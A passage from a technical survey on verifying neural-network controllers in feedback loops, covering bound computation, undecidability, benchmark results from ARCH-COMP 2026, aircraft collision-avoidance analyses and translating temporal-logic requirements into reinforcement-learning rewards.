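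(0.75 − 0.5α)x − 0.25 ≤ x′ ≤ (0.75 − 0.5α)x + 0.25.

The x in the plant and the −0.5x in the controller now partly cancel. With α = 1, the bounds give exactly [−0.5, 0.5], and repeating the calculation recovers the true range at every step. With α = 0, the bounds give [−1, 1], which never shrinks. In larger networks no slope is obviously best, so verifiers search for good ones, and the resulting bounds are usually still wider than the true range.

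The tool can reduce this excess by splitting the range of states into pieces. If it cuts [−1, 1] at zero, each unit is either on or off throughout each half, and the linear bounds become exact. Even plain interval arithmetic works with enough pieces. With twenty pieces of width 0.1, it bounds the next state within ±0.55. But splitting each of six state variables into twenty pieces produces 64 million boxes, and doing the same for twelve variables, a common number in models of drones, produces about 4 × 10¹⁵. Li and colleagues report that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once, and their verifier splits only where the bounds are inconclusive. This makes larger problems feasible, but the number of boxes can still grow exponentially with the number of variables.

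Bounds can also loosen from one step to the next. Suppose a plant rotates a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees at each step, so every state returns to its starting point after eight steps. If a tool starts with an upright square and encloses the rotated set in a new upright square at each step, the width of the square grows by a factor of 1.41 per step. After eight steps the square is sixteen times too wide, and the only source of error is the use of upright squares.

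Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, avoid much of this loss by treating all the steps as one large computation. Linear bounds then connect later states to the starting state, and the tool can split the problem both by state and by whether each ReLU is on or off. But ten steps with a 300-unit controller contain 3,000 ReLUs, and they still call scalability the central obstacle. A compromise that needs less computation, in *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2023), is to keep intervals but compute them for the plant and the network as a single system.

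### Loops that no algorithm can settle

With more computing power, a verifier could follow the loop for more steps, but determining whether the loop will ever reach an unsafe state is harder. For general systems this question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly, in finite time, for every system. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) points out that this holds for nonlinear plants with any kind of controller. It also holds for hybrid systems, which switch between modes of motion, like an aircraft that touches down and starts to roll.

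A neural network can cause the same problem on its own. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) uses a plant whose next state is just the controller's output. The proof relies on a simple computer with two counters. Each line of its program adds one to a counter, subtracts one, or jumps to another line if a counter is zero. Such a machine can carry out any computation if its counters can grow without limit, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop.

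The state of a two-counter machine is three numbers, the current line of its program and the values of the two counters. Schilling and Zimmermann construct a ReLU network with six hidden layers that computes the next state from the current one, so each pass around the loop executes one line of the program. If states at the "stop" line count as unsafe, a verifier that could decide whether each such loop is safe could also decide whether any given program stops, which no algorithm can do.

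*Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (2021) shows that stability is undecidable even for linear plants with ReLU controllers. The proof uses the fact that no algorithm can decide stability for all linear systems with clipped states. Two ReLUs are enough to clip a quantity to between −1 and 1, so the result extends to ReLU controllers.

Undecidability, like NP-completeness, is about methods that must work for every system, and many individual loops are easy to prove safe or unsafe. The two-counter construction also needs counters that can grow without limit. Real computers have finite memory, so a program could in principle explore every state, but this helps little in practice. A simulation with just three 32-bit state variables has 2⁹⁶ states, about 8 × 10²⁸, which is too many to explore.

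Schilling and Zimmermann show that, for sufficiently simple plants, a program can eventually detect that a control loop is unsafe. It computes the states the loop can reach after one step, then two, and so on, until it finds an unsafe one. If the loop is safe, the program may run forever without confirming that it is safe.

### From a finite time to all time

Many tools therefore check only a fixed number of steps. For example, *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) defines safety over a chosen number of steps, T. This makes sense for a manoeuvre that ends, such as parking. But the rover must keep visiting two stations indefinitely, and a proof for T steps does not guarantee safety after step T.

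Suppose a controller's slight bias pushes the craft one centimetre to the right at each step. The craft starts within one metre of the line and must stay within three. A tool can prove that the craft is safe for the first hundred steps, because it can be at most two metres from the line by then. The proof is correct, but a craft that starts one metre to the right will cross the limit just after step 200.

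An invariant set can close this gap. It is a set of states for which the next state is always also in the set, so a loop that starts inside never leaves. If the set contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones, the loop is safe forever.

For the two-unit controller, [−1, 1] is such a set, because one step takes it into [−0.5, 0.5]. This one-step calculation proves that the craft will never be more than one metre from the line. The bounds do not have to be tight. The linear bounds with α = 0 could not show that the error shrinks, but they put the next state in [−1, 1], which is enough. Plain interval arithmetic without splitting gives [−1.5, 1.5], which is too wide for the proof. The proof fails for the biased controller, as it should, because the rightmost state of any bounded interval moves out of it at the next step.

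Finding a suitable set is difficult. The set of all states that are not yet unsafe is usually not invariant. A car travelling at 10 metres per second, one metre from a wall, has not crashed, but it will, because it needs ten metres to stop if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared. An invariant set therefore has to exclude every combination of speed and distance that leaves too little room to stop. When a system has a dozen state variables and a neural controller, nobody can write down the boundary of such a set by inspection.

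Engineers often describe the set by a function of the state, such as a barrier function, and a Lyapunov function can also show that the craft approaches its target. The conditions on these functions are inequalities over a region of states, so Li and colleagues can check them with the same verifier that bounds a network. Undecidability then affects the search for the function. According to *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, no general method can calculate how complicated a polynomial certificate of stability must be, even for a linear plant with a ReLU controller. A failed search therefore does not show whether the loop is unstable or the certificate was too simple.

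### The model of the plant

A proof that holds for all time still holds only for the model. Suppose the position readings reach the two-unit controller three steps late, and the model leaves this delay out. The real craft then follows

x(t+1) = x(t) − 0.5x(t−3).

If the craft has been sitting one metre from the line when the controller is switched on, it crosses the line and reaches 1.25 metres on the other side. It then swings back to 1.5 metres, and the swings keep growing. The proof that the craft never leaves [−1, 1] is valid, but it assumes that readings arrive on time.

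The usual precaution is to add a disturbance d to the model and require the proof to hold for every d up to some limit. The loop becomes x′ = 0.5x + d, and [−1, 1] remains invariant as long as d stays between −0.5 and 0.5. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) uses a method that looks for the worst possible disturbance, which can represent errors in the model as well as outside forces such as wind. But somebody has to choose the limit, and 0.5 would have been too low for the delayed loop, where the old readings have the same effect as a disturbance of 0.75 by the fourth step. Only measurements on the real machine can justify the limit, and measurements of rare disturbances have the same statistical problems as tests of rare failures.

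### The requirement

A verifier also checks only the property it is given. Katz and colleagues checked whether networks ever gave "clear of conflict" the worst rating of any advice when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. The requirement was that this should never happen, but it did in 35 networks. The researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, which may have been to turn, so the fault was in the requirement. Engineers can notice such a mistake more easily when a proof fails, because the failure gives them an example to examine.

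Requirements can also be correct but too weak. The properties in the Reluplex study concern the advice a network gives in a single situation. Proving that aircraft following this advice avoid each other requires a model of how both aircraft move, and Katz and colleagues left that proof to future work.

When a controller's input is a camera image, even writing the requirement is difficult. The controller should steer correctly whenever the image shows a taxiway, but no known formula separates images that show a taxiway from all other arrays of pixels. In one case study, Lin and colleagues analyse an aircraft that taxis along a centreline using a wing-mounted camera. A neural network estimates from each image how far the aircraft is from the line and which way it is heading. They replace the camera and this network with the assumption that the estimates are wrong by at most a fixed amount.

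In the two-unit loop, the same assumption gives x′ = x − 0.5(x + e), where e is the error in the estimated position. The interval [−1, 1] is still invariant if e never exceeds one metre in either direction. Lin and colleagues point out that the assumption loses no generality, because one can always choose a limit large enough to contain every error that occurs in service. However, nobody knows in advance how large that limit has to be, and the proof will fail if it is very large. The proof that the steering is safe therefore depends on whether the camera system can be wrong by more than a metre, for example in glare or on a wet surface. For now, engineers have to answer that mainly by testing.

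### The arithmetic

Most proofs treat a network as a function of real numbers, but the onboard computer stores a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives a simple example. In standard double precision with downward rounding, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, because the computer cannot store 2⁵³ + 1 exactly. Reordered as 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, the same sum gives 1. Parallel hardware may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, so the same network can give different outputs for the same input.

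Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can be sound for a network computed in real numbers and still give bounds that the deployed floating-point network exceeds. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic doesn't solve this, because its proof would still be about the real-number network. Rounding inside the verifier is a separate problem. Reluplex checked its accumulated error every 5,000 steps, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, later found inputs that contradicted the results of a supposedly complete verifier.

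This gap is easier to narrow than the other two. If engineers can bound the rounding error for every order of operations the hardware may use, they can treat that error as another disturbance. In the two-unit loop, the interval [−1, 1] tolerates disturbances of up to 0.5, far more than rounding would cause. Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which can keep the rounding error within a known limit. But some properties leave no margin for error. The collision-avoidance networks score five possible instructions and issue the one with the lowest score, so when two scores are almost equal, a difference in the last digit can change the instruction.

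## What verification tools have proved in benchmark tests

The hardness theorems leave open how much a verifier can prove about controllers that people actually train. Much of the evidence comes from ARCH-COMP, an annual competition in which research groups run their tools on shared test problems, or benchmarks. Each benchmark includes a trained network, equations of motion, a set of starting states and a requirement. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 results of four tools on 12 benchmarks. The networks are small, with at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The longest requirement covers 40 seconds, and most cover ten seconds or less.

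### The 2026 competition

In most of these benchmarks, the network receives the state at fixed intervals and holds its output constant in between. For each interval, a tool bounds the network's output over all the states the system could be in, then uses the equations of motion to enclose all the states the system could reach by the next reading. If the whole enclosure meets the requirement, every run meets it too.

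The tools differ mainly in the shapes they use for these enclosures. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, whose curved boundaries can follow a set of states as it bends. JuliaReach encloses the motion in polynomials with error bounds, and the network's outputs in zonotopes, which have flat sides. CROWN-Reach combines similar polynomials with the linear bounds of the verifier that Li and colleagues describe. Immrax uses intervals and polytopes. It models the network as updating its output continuously instead of at discrete times, so it solves a slightly different problem.

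The table shows how the other three tools did on some of the benchmarks. "Violated" means the tool found a run that breaks the requirement, and "undecided" means it found neither a proof nor a violation.

| Benchmark | Period | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | 5 s | proved in 3.2 s | proved in 2.9 s | proved in 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor | 5 s | proved in 33 s | proved in 3,466 s | undecided |
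| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | undecided | no result | undecided |
| CartPole | 10 s | proved in 227 s, smaller starting set | undecided | no result |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | 1 s | undecided | proved in 67 s | proved in 825 s |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" | 0.4 s | violated | violated | violated |
| Navigation, standard training | 6 s | proved in 412 s | proved in 135 s | undecided |
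| Navigation, set-based training | 6 s | proved in 2.3 s | proved in 22 s | proved in 7.6 s |

The organisers kept the 2025 benchmarks, and the tools settled essentially the same cases as the year before. The main change was speed. JuliaReach verified the "less robust" double pendulum in 14 minutes instead of 40 after its developers rewrote some of its libraries.

The quadrotor is a drone with twelve state variables. Its three position and three velocity variables can each start anywhere from −0.4 to 0.4, and it must settle at an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took a hundred times as long as CORA. JuliaReach found a proof only for starting values within 0.004 of zero, which is a trillionth of the original volume because the range is a hundred times narrower in each of six dimensions. However, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both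 proved a double-pendulum case that CORA could not.

The docking controller was trained with reinforcement learning. Its spacecraft starts between 99 and 150 metres from the target and must obey a speed limit of 0.2 metres per second plus about 0.002 for every metre of distance. The controller looked safe in simulation, but no tool could prove that it was. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear form of the speed limit. The starting set also leaves little margin for error, because the fastest permitted start is 0.396 metres per second and the limit at 99 metres is 0.403. When JuliaReach's developers halved the range of starting velocities, the tool found a proof in about seven seconds.

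In CartPole, a cart has to balance a pole and bring it almost exactly to rest within eight seconds. The network acts every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second run has 500 control steps, and each step can add excess width to the computed enclosure of the reachable states. Only CORA found a proof, and it covers a starting set 40% as wide as the original in each of its four dimensions, or less than 3% of the original volume.

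The "more robust" double-pendulum controller must meet a stricter requirement than the other, so the results do not mean that it is the worse one. Both controllers start with every angle and angular velocity between 1.0 and 1.3, but the "more robust" one must keep them all between −1.5 and 1.5, while the other may let them range from −1.7 to 2. The competition tested neither controller against the other's requirement.

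### Training that makes a proof easier

The navigation benchmark compares two networks trained to drive a robot around a square obstacle so that it is inside a goal region after six seconds. Both networks have two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs. One learned from individual states by ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other learned from sets of states. Wendl, Koller and colleagues developed the set-based approach for reinforcement learning in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

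The method trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates the reward that will follow. It replaces each state with a small set of states around it and computes an enclosure, a set that contains all the resulting outputs. The critic's loss has one term for the error at the centre of this enclosure and another for robustness. Together, these terms shrink the enclosure towards the target value. The actor's training uses sets in a similar way. Training therefore penalises networks whose outputs vary widely over a small set of inputs. Such networks also make a verifier's enclosures grow.

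Small differences in how fast a tool's enclosure widens matter because they compound over the robot's 30 control decisions. If the starting box is 0.2 wide and the enclosure widens by 5% at each step, it ends up 0.86 wide and still fits into the goal region, which is 1 wide. If it widens by 15% at each step, it ends up 13 wide. The tool would then have to cut the starting box into 14 strips in each direction, or almost 200 pieces, for each piece to fit.

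In the competition, the set-trained network was also easier to verify than the standard one. CORA verified it about 180 times faster than the standard network, which it could verify only by repeated splitting. CROWN-Reach needed 640 pieces for the standard network and 25 for the set-trained one. JuliaReach could verify only the set-trained network.

These results show that set-based training made the robot's safety easier to prove, not that it made the robot safer, since both controllers meet the requirement. Engineers can therefore choose a training method with the later proof in mind. The evidence comes from a single pair of networks, and Wendl's co-authors include CORA's developers, but the set-trained network was also easier to verify with two tools from other groups. The competition did not compare how well the two controllers performed in other respects.

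### Collision avoidance, alone and in the loop

Katz and colleagues did not establish whether the unmanned-aircraft networks, known as ACAS Xu, keep aircraft apart. Bak and Tran (2022) examined that question in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They assumed, in the system's favour, that sensors are perfect, that the aircraft obeys each instruction at once, and that the other aircraft, the intruder, flies straight at constant speed.

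Bak and Tran worked backwards from near misses, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. They divided all possible near misses into about 1.27 million groups. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been a second earlier, and ran the networks on those states, rounded to a grid, to see whether the advice would have led to the near miss. They repeated this, going back one second at a time. If no earlier state fitted the networks' advice, the near misses in that group could not happen. If they got back to a state where the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, they had found a possible failure.

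The search found failures in less than a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed them without rounding, the original networks produced near misses too. In one encounter, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into danger.

Random simulation finds some of these failures but misses others. Simulations with both aircraft at the same altitude averaged 17 near misses per 1.5 million encounters. When the aircraft started at different altitudes and converged, the average was 0.07, or about one near miss in 21 million encounters. In 150 million simulations of these converging encounters, the system's own aircraft flew no faster than 343 feet per second in any failure, but the backward search found a failure at 964 feet per second.

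Bak and Tran obtained a proof for speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second in about 32 minutes. The proof covers a version of the system that rounds its inputs before passing them to the networks, but not the original. Engineers could deploy the rounded version, usually with a small loss of performance.

A related system, VerticalCAS, tells pilots to climb or descend. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) introduced it as a notional example loosely based on an early prototype of the ACAS X family. The version in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) replaced a 1.22-gigabyte table with networks of 103 kilobytes. The networks matched the table's advice only 94.9% of the time, so a safety proof for the table would not carry over to them.

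In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) looked for proofs about vertical collision avoidance that hold for unlimited time. They started from a control envelope, a set of rules for which instructions are allowed in each situation. Other researchers had already proved that any controller obeying these rules is safe. Teuber and colleagues showed that a network is therefore also safe if its output always stays inside the envelope. A verifier then only has to check the network's inputs and outputs against the rules, without following the aircraft step by step.

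The system uses a different network depending on its previous instruction. For an intruder in level flight, the networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed. The six used after stronger instructions failed, and the tool mapped about 5,000 to 49,000 unsafe regions for each. In one case, the system tells the pilot to climb and then to descend, and a near miss follows six seconds later. If the intruder may also climb or descend, even the two networks that passed can fail. The analysis excluded cases where the system reports "clear of conflict".

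The 2026 competition used smaller VerticalCAS networks and a much narrower test, which covers ten seconds, a four-foot range of starting heights and four starting climb rates. A run fails if the vertical distance ever drops to 100 feet or less, but a failure need not end in a near miss, because the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from losing horizontal separation. Two of the four cases are safe if the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, and only one is safe if the pilot always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together. No proof reported in the competition covers every sequence of permitted responses.

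### Two newer methods

In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande and colleagues treat all the control steps as one large computation. They tested their tool on 12 cases from the 2025 benchmarks. The requirement holds in eight of these cases, and their tool proved it in six, while CORA proved it in five. In the other four the requirement is false, and a tool was credited with solving the case if it computed a reachable set. Including those four, the new tool solved ten cases, CORA eight and immrax seven. No tool proved the requirement in the quadrotor or docking cases.

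The speed-up over earlier tools of the same type is larger, between 3.5 and 1,000 times. For Unicycle, a simple model of a car, the new tool took 79 seconds, while one earlier tool took over an hour and another took four and a half hours. CORA was faster, at 13 seconds. Akinwande and colleagues suggest this is because their tool reports each set as an upright box, which fits poorly when the car's turning rotates the set. Their tool can also split the states at intermediate steps instead of only at the start. In two tests with the same number of pieces, this made the final enclosure 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller.

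Akinwande and colleagues replaced continuous motion with discrete steps, so their results are not directly comparable with the competition's. CORA proved the quadrotor requirement in the competition but not in their tests. Some requirements also change from true to false. In one benchmark, a cart on a frictionless spring must reach a goal region within five seconds. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that two controllers do this in continuous time, but both controllers fail in the discrete version.

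The discrete model's time-stepping explains much of the difference. Without control, the continuous cart swings with constant amplitude. The discrete model uses the velocity and acceleration at the start of each step for the whole step, which multiplies the amplitude by √(1 + δ²) for a step of δ seconds. With half-second steps, the amplitude triples over ten steps, so the modeled cart swings much too widely to hit the goal. A proof about the discrete model would not be reliable evidence about the continuous cart, even if every other part of the model were exact.

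*The FABRIC Strategy*, the other 2026 method from Akinwande and colleagues, works forwards from the starting states and backwards from the goal. For example, the craft that halves its error at each step might have to be within 0.1 metres of the line after four steps. If it starts in [−1, 1], it will be in [−0.25, 0.25] after two steps. Working backwards, it will reach the goal if it is within 0.4 metres of the line with two steps left. Since [−0.25, 0.25] lies inside [−0.4, 0.4], the craft always reaches the goal.

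Backward steps usually take more computation than forward ones, so Akinwande and colleagues used them only for the last three of Unicycle's 50 steps. With the largest network, forward analysis alone took 2,928 seconds to prove both that the car reaches its goal and that it avoids unsafe states. The combined method needed separate runs of 385 seconds for the goal and 409 for safety, which made it 3.7 times as fast overall. For the smaller networks, it was just over twice as fast. On the easier cart benchmark, the combined method took about 17 seconds, compared with two for forward analysis, and on a six-dimensional aircraft model it took about twice as long as forward analysis.

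### What the benchmarks leave out

The organisers chose the competition's benchmarks by compromise, and acknowledge that they may suit some tools better than others. The share of solved cases is therefore a poor estimate of how often a tool would succeed on an industrial controller. Most of the networks learned by imitating a conventional controller or a table. Sasaki and colleagues mention reinforcement learning only for docking and navigation. Each requirement ends after a fixed time, so none resembles the rover's task of visiting two stations repeatedly.

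Many of the starting sets are also tiny. In Unicycle, the car starts in a square 0.05 units wide, with its heading known to within 0.01 radians, so a proof from that set covers far less than a vehicle's normal operation. Covering a ten-by-ten area and every heading would take about 25 million such sets. At CORA's eight seconds each, that is more than six years of computing for a single narrow range of speeds, although many proofs can run in parallel.

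In these benchmarks, the dynamics are known exactly or almost exactly. The Unicycle benchmark includes a disturbance of at most 0.0001. The Airplane benchmark sets the mass, moments of inertia and gravity to 1, and treats the aerodynamic forces as part of the forces that the controller commands. Three tools showed that the Airplane controller violates its requirement. That result holds for those equations, but it is little evidence about any real aircraft.

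The controllers also receive the exact state, which real sensors cannot provide. Lin and colleagues measured the effect of sensor error on a simulated rover with one obstacle. They compared their method with NNV 2.0, which propagates sets of states as the competition's tools do. The region NNV marked as possibly unsafe was 1.9 times as large as theirs over half a second and 3.2 times as large over 2.5 seconds. But their method needs a grid over all the states, and that grid would be far too large for the quadrotor's twelve variables.

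For the aircraft that taxis by camera, Lin and colleagues measured the perception network's errors on test images from a flight simulator. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway if the errors never exceed a bound that covers 99.68% of those images. With a slightly larger bound, covering 99.7%, the worst combination of errors drives the aircraft off the runway. Errors on about three test images in a thousand exceeded the bound used in the proof, and the proportion could be higher on a real runway.

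## How a logical requirement is turned into a reward

The competition's tools check an already trained controller. The other approach is to train the controller on the requirement itself by turning an LTL formula into a reward. This is difficult because the formula applies to a whole run, while the controller gets a reward at each step. If an engineer gives the rover a reward of 1 whenever it is at station B, the rover will drive to B, push against the outer wall and stay there, earning a reward at almost every step and never returning to A. The engineer wants to reward only visits to B that follow a visit to A, but the rover's position does not show whether it has been to A.

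### An automaton for the rover

The usual solution is to add a small memory. A program translates the formula into an automaton, a finite-state machine that changes state at each step according to which basic statements are true. For the rover's requirement, G F a ∧ G F b ∧ G ¬t, four states are enough. The table shows how the automaton's next state depends on where the rover has just arrived.

| Current state | At A | At B | In the trap | Anywhere else |
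|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for A | waiting for B | waiting for A | trapped | waiting for A |
| Waiting for B | waiting for B | tour complete | trapped | waiting for B |
| Tour complete | waiting for B | waiting for A | trapped | waiting for A |
| Trapped | trapped | trapped | trapped | trapped |

"Tour complete" is the only accepting state. The automaton accepts a run if the run visits an accepting state infinitely often (the Büchi condition). The formula doesn't specify which station comes first, but the automaton can wait for A and then for B without rejecting any valid run, because a run that visits both stations infinitely often always has another A ahead of it and another B after that. "Tour complete" has to be a separate state that lasts only one step. If "waiting for A" were the accepting state instead, the automaton would accept a run in which the rover visited B once and then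 stopped for good.

Some formulas need a nondeterministic automaton, which can have several possible moves for the same input. F G up, for example, requires that the pendulum eventually stay up forever, but an observer can never be sure that it won't fall again. The automaton for this formula can stay in its first part while the pendulum rises and falls, and can jump to its second part at any time. After the jump, a single fall means rejection. In a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA), all accepting states lie in a second part that is deterministic. The rover's automaton is a simple LDBA because it is deterministic throughout. During training, the jump becomes an extra action, and the learner has to find out when to take it.

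Hasanbeig and colleagues chose LDBAs over deterministic Rabin automata. The size of a Rabin automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Its acceptance condition is also more complicated, because a run must visit some states infinitely often and others only finitely often.

### Running the automaton alongside the rover

The learner now treats the rover's cell s and the automaton's state q as one combined state (s, q). When the rover moves to a new cell s′, the automaton reads what is true there and moves to q′. The probabilities come from the original MDP:

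P((s, q), a, (s′, q′)) = P(s, a, s′) if the automaton goes from q to q′ on reading s′, and 0 otherwise.

This combination is called the product MDP. For the rover, it has 25 × 4 = 100 states, but only 48 can occur, because "tour complete" is possible only at B and "trapped" only in the trap. The program only has to store the automaton's current state and update it after each move. It does not have to build the product or be given the probabilities.

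The reward is 1 when the automaton enters "tour complete" and 0 otherwise. The rover starts at A, so the automaton first enters that state when the rover reaches B, which takes at least eight moves. Staying at B earns nothing more. To earn the next reward, the rover must go back to A and return to B, which takes at least sixteen moves.

The policy can also use the automaton's state. If a rover is in the middle of a corridor with a station at each end, its position doesn't determine which way it should go, but the automaton's state does, because it records which station comes next.

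An automaton with rewards attached to its transitions is a reward machine. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) defines a reward machine as a finite set of internal states with two rules, one for the next internal state and one for the reward. An engineer can also write a reward machine without starting from a formula.

### Logically-constrained reinforcement learning

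*Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2018) used this construction to learn policies for LTL requirements without first estimating a model of the system. Its automata can have several sets of accepting states, and a run must visit every set infinitely often. The program keeps a list of the sets still to be visited, gives a fixed reward when the automaton enters one of them, and crosses that set off. When the automaton has visited the last set on the list, the program refills the list with all the other sets. With one set for A and another for B, the rover would receive two rewards per tour instead of one.

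In a finite MDP, a rover following a fixed policy eventually settles into a group of states that it keeps revisiting. If the group includes a state from every accepting set, the rewards never stop. If any set is missing, the list is never refilled and the rewards run out. From this, Hasanbeig and colleagues derive two theorems. If some policy can satisfy the formula, Q-learning finds, in the limit, one that satisfies it with the highest possible probability. If none can, the method converges to a policy that visits as many of the accepting sets as possible.

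The theorems assume a finite MDP and a learner that tries every action in every combined state infinitely often. Training therefore has to restart the rover regularly, since a trapped rover learns nothing more. The theorems also assume a suitable discount factor. *LCRL* (Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate, 2022) describes software that applies the discount only when a reward arrives. The first reward counts in full, the next is multiplied by η, the one after that by η², and so on, so a long tour is discounted no more than a short one.

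But η still has to be high enough. Suppose a careful policy gets stuck before its first reward with probability 0.2 and otherwise tours for ever, so its satisfaction probability is 0.8. A reckless policy starts touring at once but falls into the trap on 1% of tours, so its satisfaction probability is 0. With η = 0.9 and a reward of 1 per tour, the careful policy is worth 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8 and the reckless one 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.99) = 9.2. The learner would choose the reckless policy. If d is the chance of falling in on each tour, the careful policy wins only when

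η > 0.25/(0.25 + d).

For d = 0.01, η must exceed 0.96, and for d = 0.0001 it must exceed 0.9996, but the learner does not know d in advance. Alur and colleagues make the same point about the original reward, citing earlier work showing that it does not always preserve the best policy when the discount factor must be below 1.

### The certified probability

While it learns, the program also estimates the highest achievable satisfaction probability, which Hasanbeig and colleagues call a certificate. It counts how often each action has led to each next state and uses the frequencies in place of the unknown transition probabilities. The estimate starts at 0 for states where the automaton has reached a dead end, such as "trapped", and at 1 everywhere else. After each step, the program updates the estimate for the current state:

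estimate(s) ← max over actions a of Σ frequency(s, a, s′) × estimate(s′).

In the cell above the trap, going east has one chance in twenty of ending in the trap, so that action is worth at most 0.95. Going north is worth 1, because slips only go sideways. The program keeps the larger value.

In two grid worlds, the results matched those of PRISM, a program that computes satisfaction probabilities from a complete model. But the certificate is an estimate without an error bound, and the theorem behind it guarantees only that it converges eventually. The certificate also describes the policy that is best according to the recorded frequencies, which may not be the policy the learner has reached when training stops.

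The update rule can also overestimate the probability of satisfying the requirement. If a wall cuts the rover off from B, no policy can satisfy the requirement. But the estimate stays at 1, because the rover can avoid the trap forever and "waiting for B" is not a dead end in the automaton. The rule estimates the highest probability of avoiding the automaton's dead ends, which equals the satisfaction probability only if a rover that avoids them can also complete the task.

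### Experiments

One early experiment used nearly the same task as the rover's. A robot on a five-by-five grid had to visit two areas repeatedly and avoid a third. Hasanbeig and colleagues' method found the same routes in 50 iterations that an earlier method, based on a Rabin automaton, found in 600. Their automaton had three states instead of six, so its product with the grid had 75 states instead of 150.

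Hasanbeig and colleagues also tested the method on video games. In a version of Pacman with more than 80,000 states, it found a stable winning policy after about 80,000 episodes, while ordinary Q-learning with a reward for winning found none. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, the player must fetch a key and carry it to a door while avoiding a rolling skull. A well-known deep-learning method had averaged a score of zero in this game. Their learner opened the door after 10,000 episodes, which took just over a day on an ordinary computer. However, they had reduced the screen to about 700,000 discrete states, and the formula given to the learner specified that the key came before the door.

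The later software paper has a better test of the probabilities. Hasanbeig and colleagues trained on each task ten times and compared the learned estimate with PRISM's value. The table gives the means and standard errors for some of the tasks. In the table's frozen-lake tasks, the robot must visit four regions in order on slippery ground.

| Task | States | Learned estimate | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
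| Visiting two regions repeatedly | 25 | 0.994 ± 0.006 | 1 |
| Frozen lake, small | 120 | 0.846 ± 0.135 | 0.973 |
| Frozen lake, medium | 400 | 0.735 ± 0.235 | 0.972 |
| Frozen lake, large | 1,600 | 0.947 ± 0.011 | 0.947 |
| Pacman, small | 729,000 | 0.290 ± 0.035 | timed out |
| Pacman, large | 4,251,000 | 0.282 ± 0.049 | timed out |

The estimate for the medium lake was 0.24 too low, although the one for the large lake was right. An engineer could not have worked out the correct value for the medium lake from the learned figures alone. For Pacman there is no correct value to compare with, because the model was too large for PRISM. Learned estimates are hardest to check for systems of that size, where they are also most useful.

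In another test, the researchers tried 25 combinations of discount factor and learning rate on an easier frozen lake, where the best policy succeeds 99.83% of the time. The trained policies succeeded 95.7% of the time on average, which the researchers present as evidence that the method is robust to poor settings. That seems fair for a game, but a safety-critical system with these success rates would fail about 25 times as often as it would under the best policy.

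For continuous states, the evidence is only experimental. Hasanbeig and colleagues used a separate neural network for each state of the automaton because a single network that took the automaton's state as an input performed poorly. They tested the method on a simulated rover that starts at a random safe place in a Martian canyon and has to reach sites with possible signs of water without climbing dangerous slopes. The trained rover succeeded in 99 of 100 trials in one region and 98 of 100 in another. Even in the first region, the true failure rate could be as high as 4.7% at 95% confidence.

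The learned values in this experiment are a poor measure of the probability of success. In the first region, the network's policy had an expected discounted reward of 0.0203. The policy from a rival method, which divided the map into small cells, had a reward of only 0.0015, but it also succeeded in 99 of 100 trials. With an ordinary discount factor of 0.9, the reward depends heavily on how soon the rover arrives.

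### A return that approaches the probability

In 2019, Alper Kamil Bozkurt and co-workers devised a scheme whose return can be read as a probability. As Alur and colleagues describe it, the scheme uses two discount factors. Each visit to an accepting state earns a reward of 1 − γ_B, and the learner multiplies all later rewards by γ_B. All other states give no reward and have a discount factor γ, which is closer to 1.

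If there were no discount between visits, a run with infinitely many visits would earn

(1 − γ_B)(1 + γ_B + γ_B² + …) = 1.

A run with only k visits earns 1 − γ_B^k. For ten visits, this is 0.65 if γ_B = 0.9 and 0.10 if γ_B = 0.99, and it falls towards zero as γ_B approaches 1. Runs that satisfy the formula therefore count as 1 and all others as nearly 0, so the average over runs is close to the satisfaction probability. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation* (Bozkurt, Belta and Lin, 2025) states as a theorem that the expected return approaches the satisfaction probability as the discount factor γ approaches 1.

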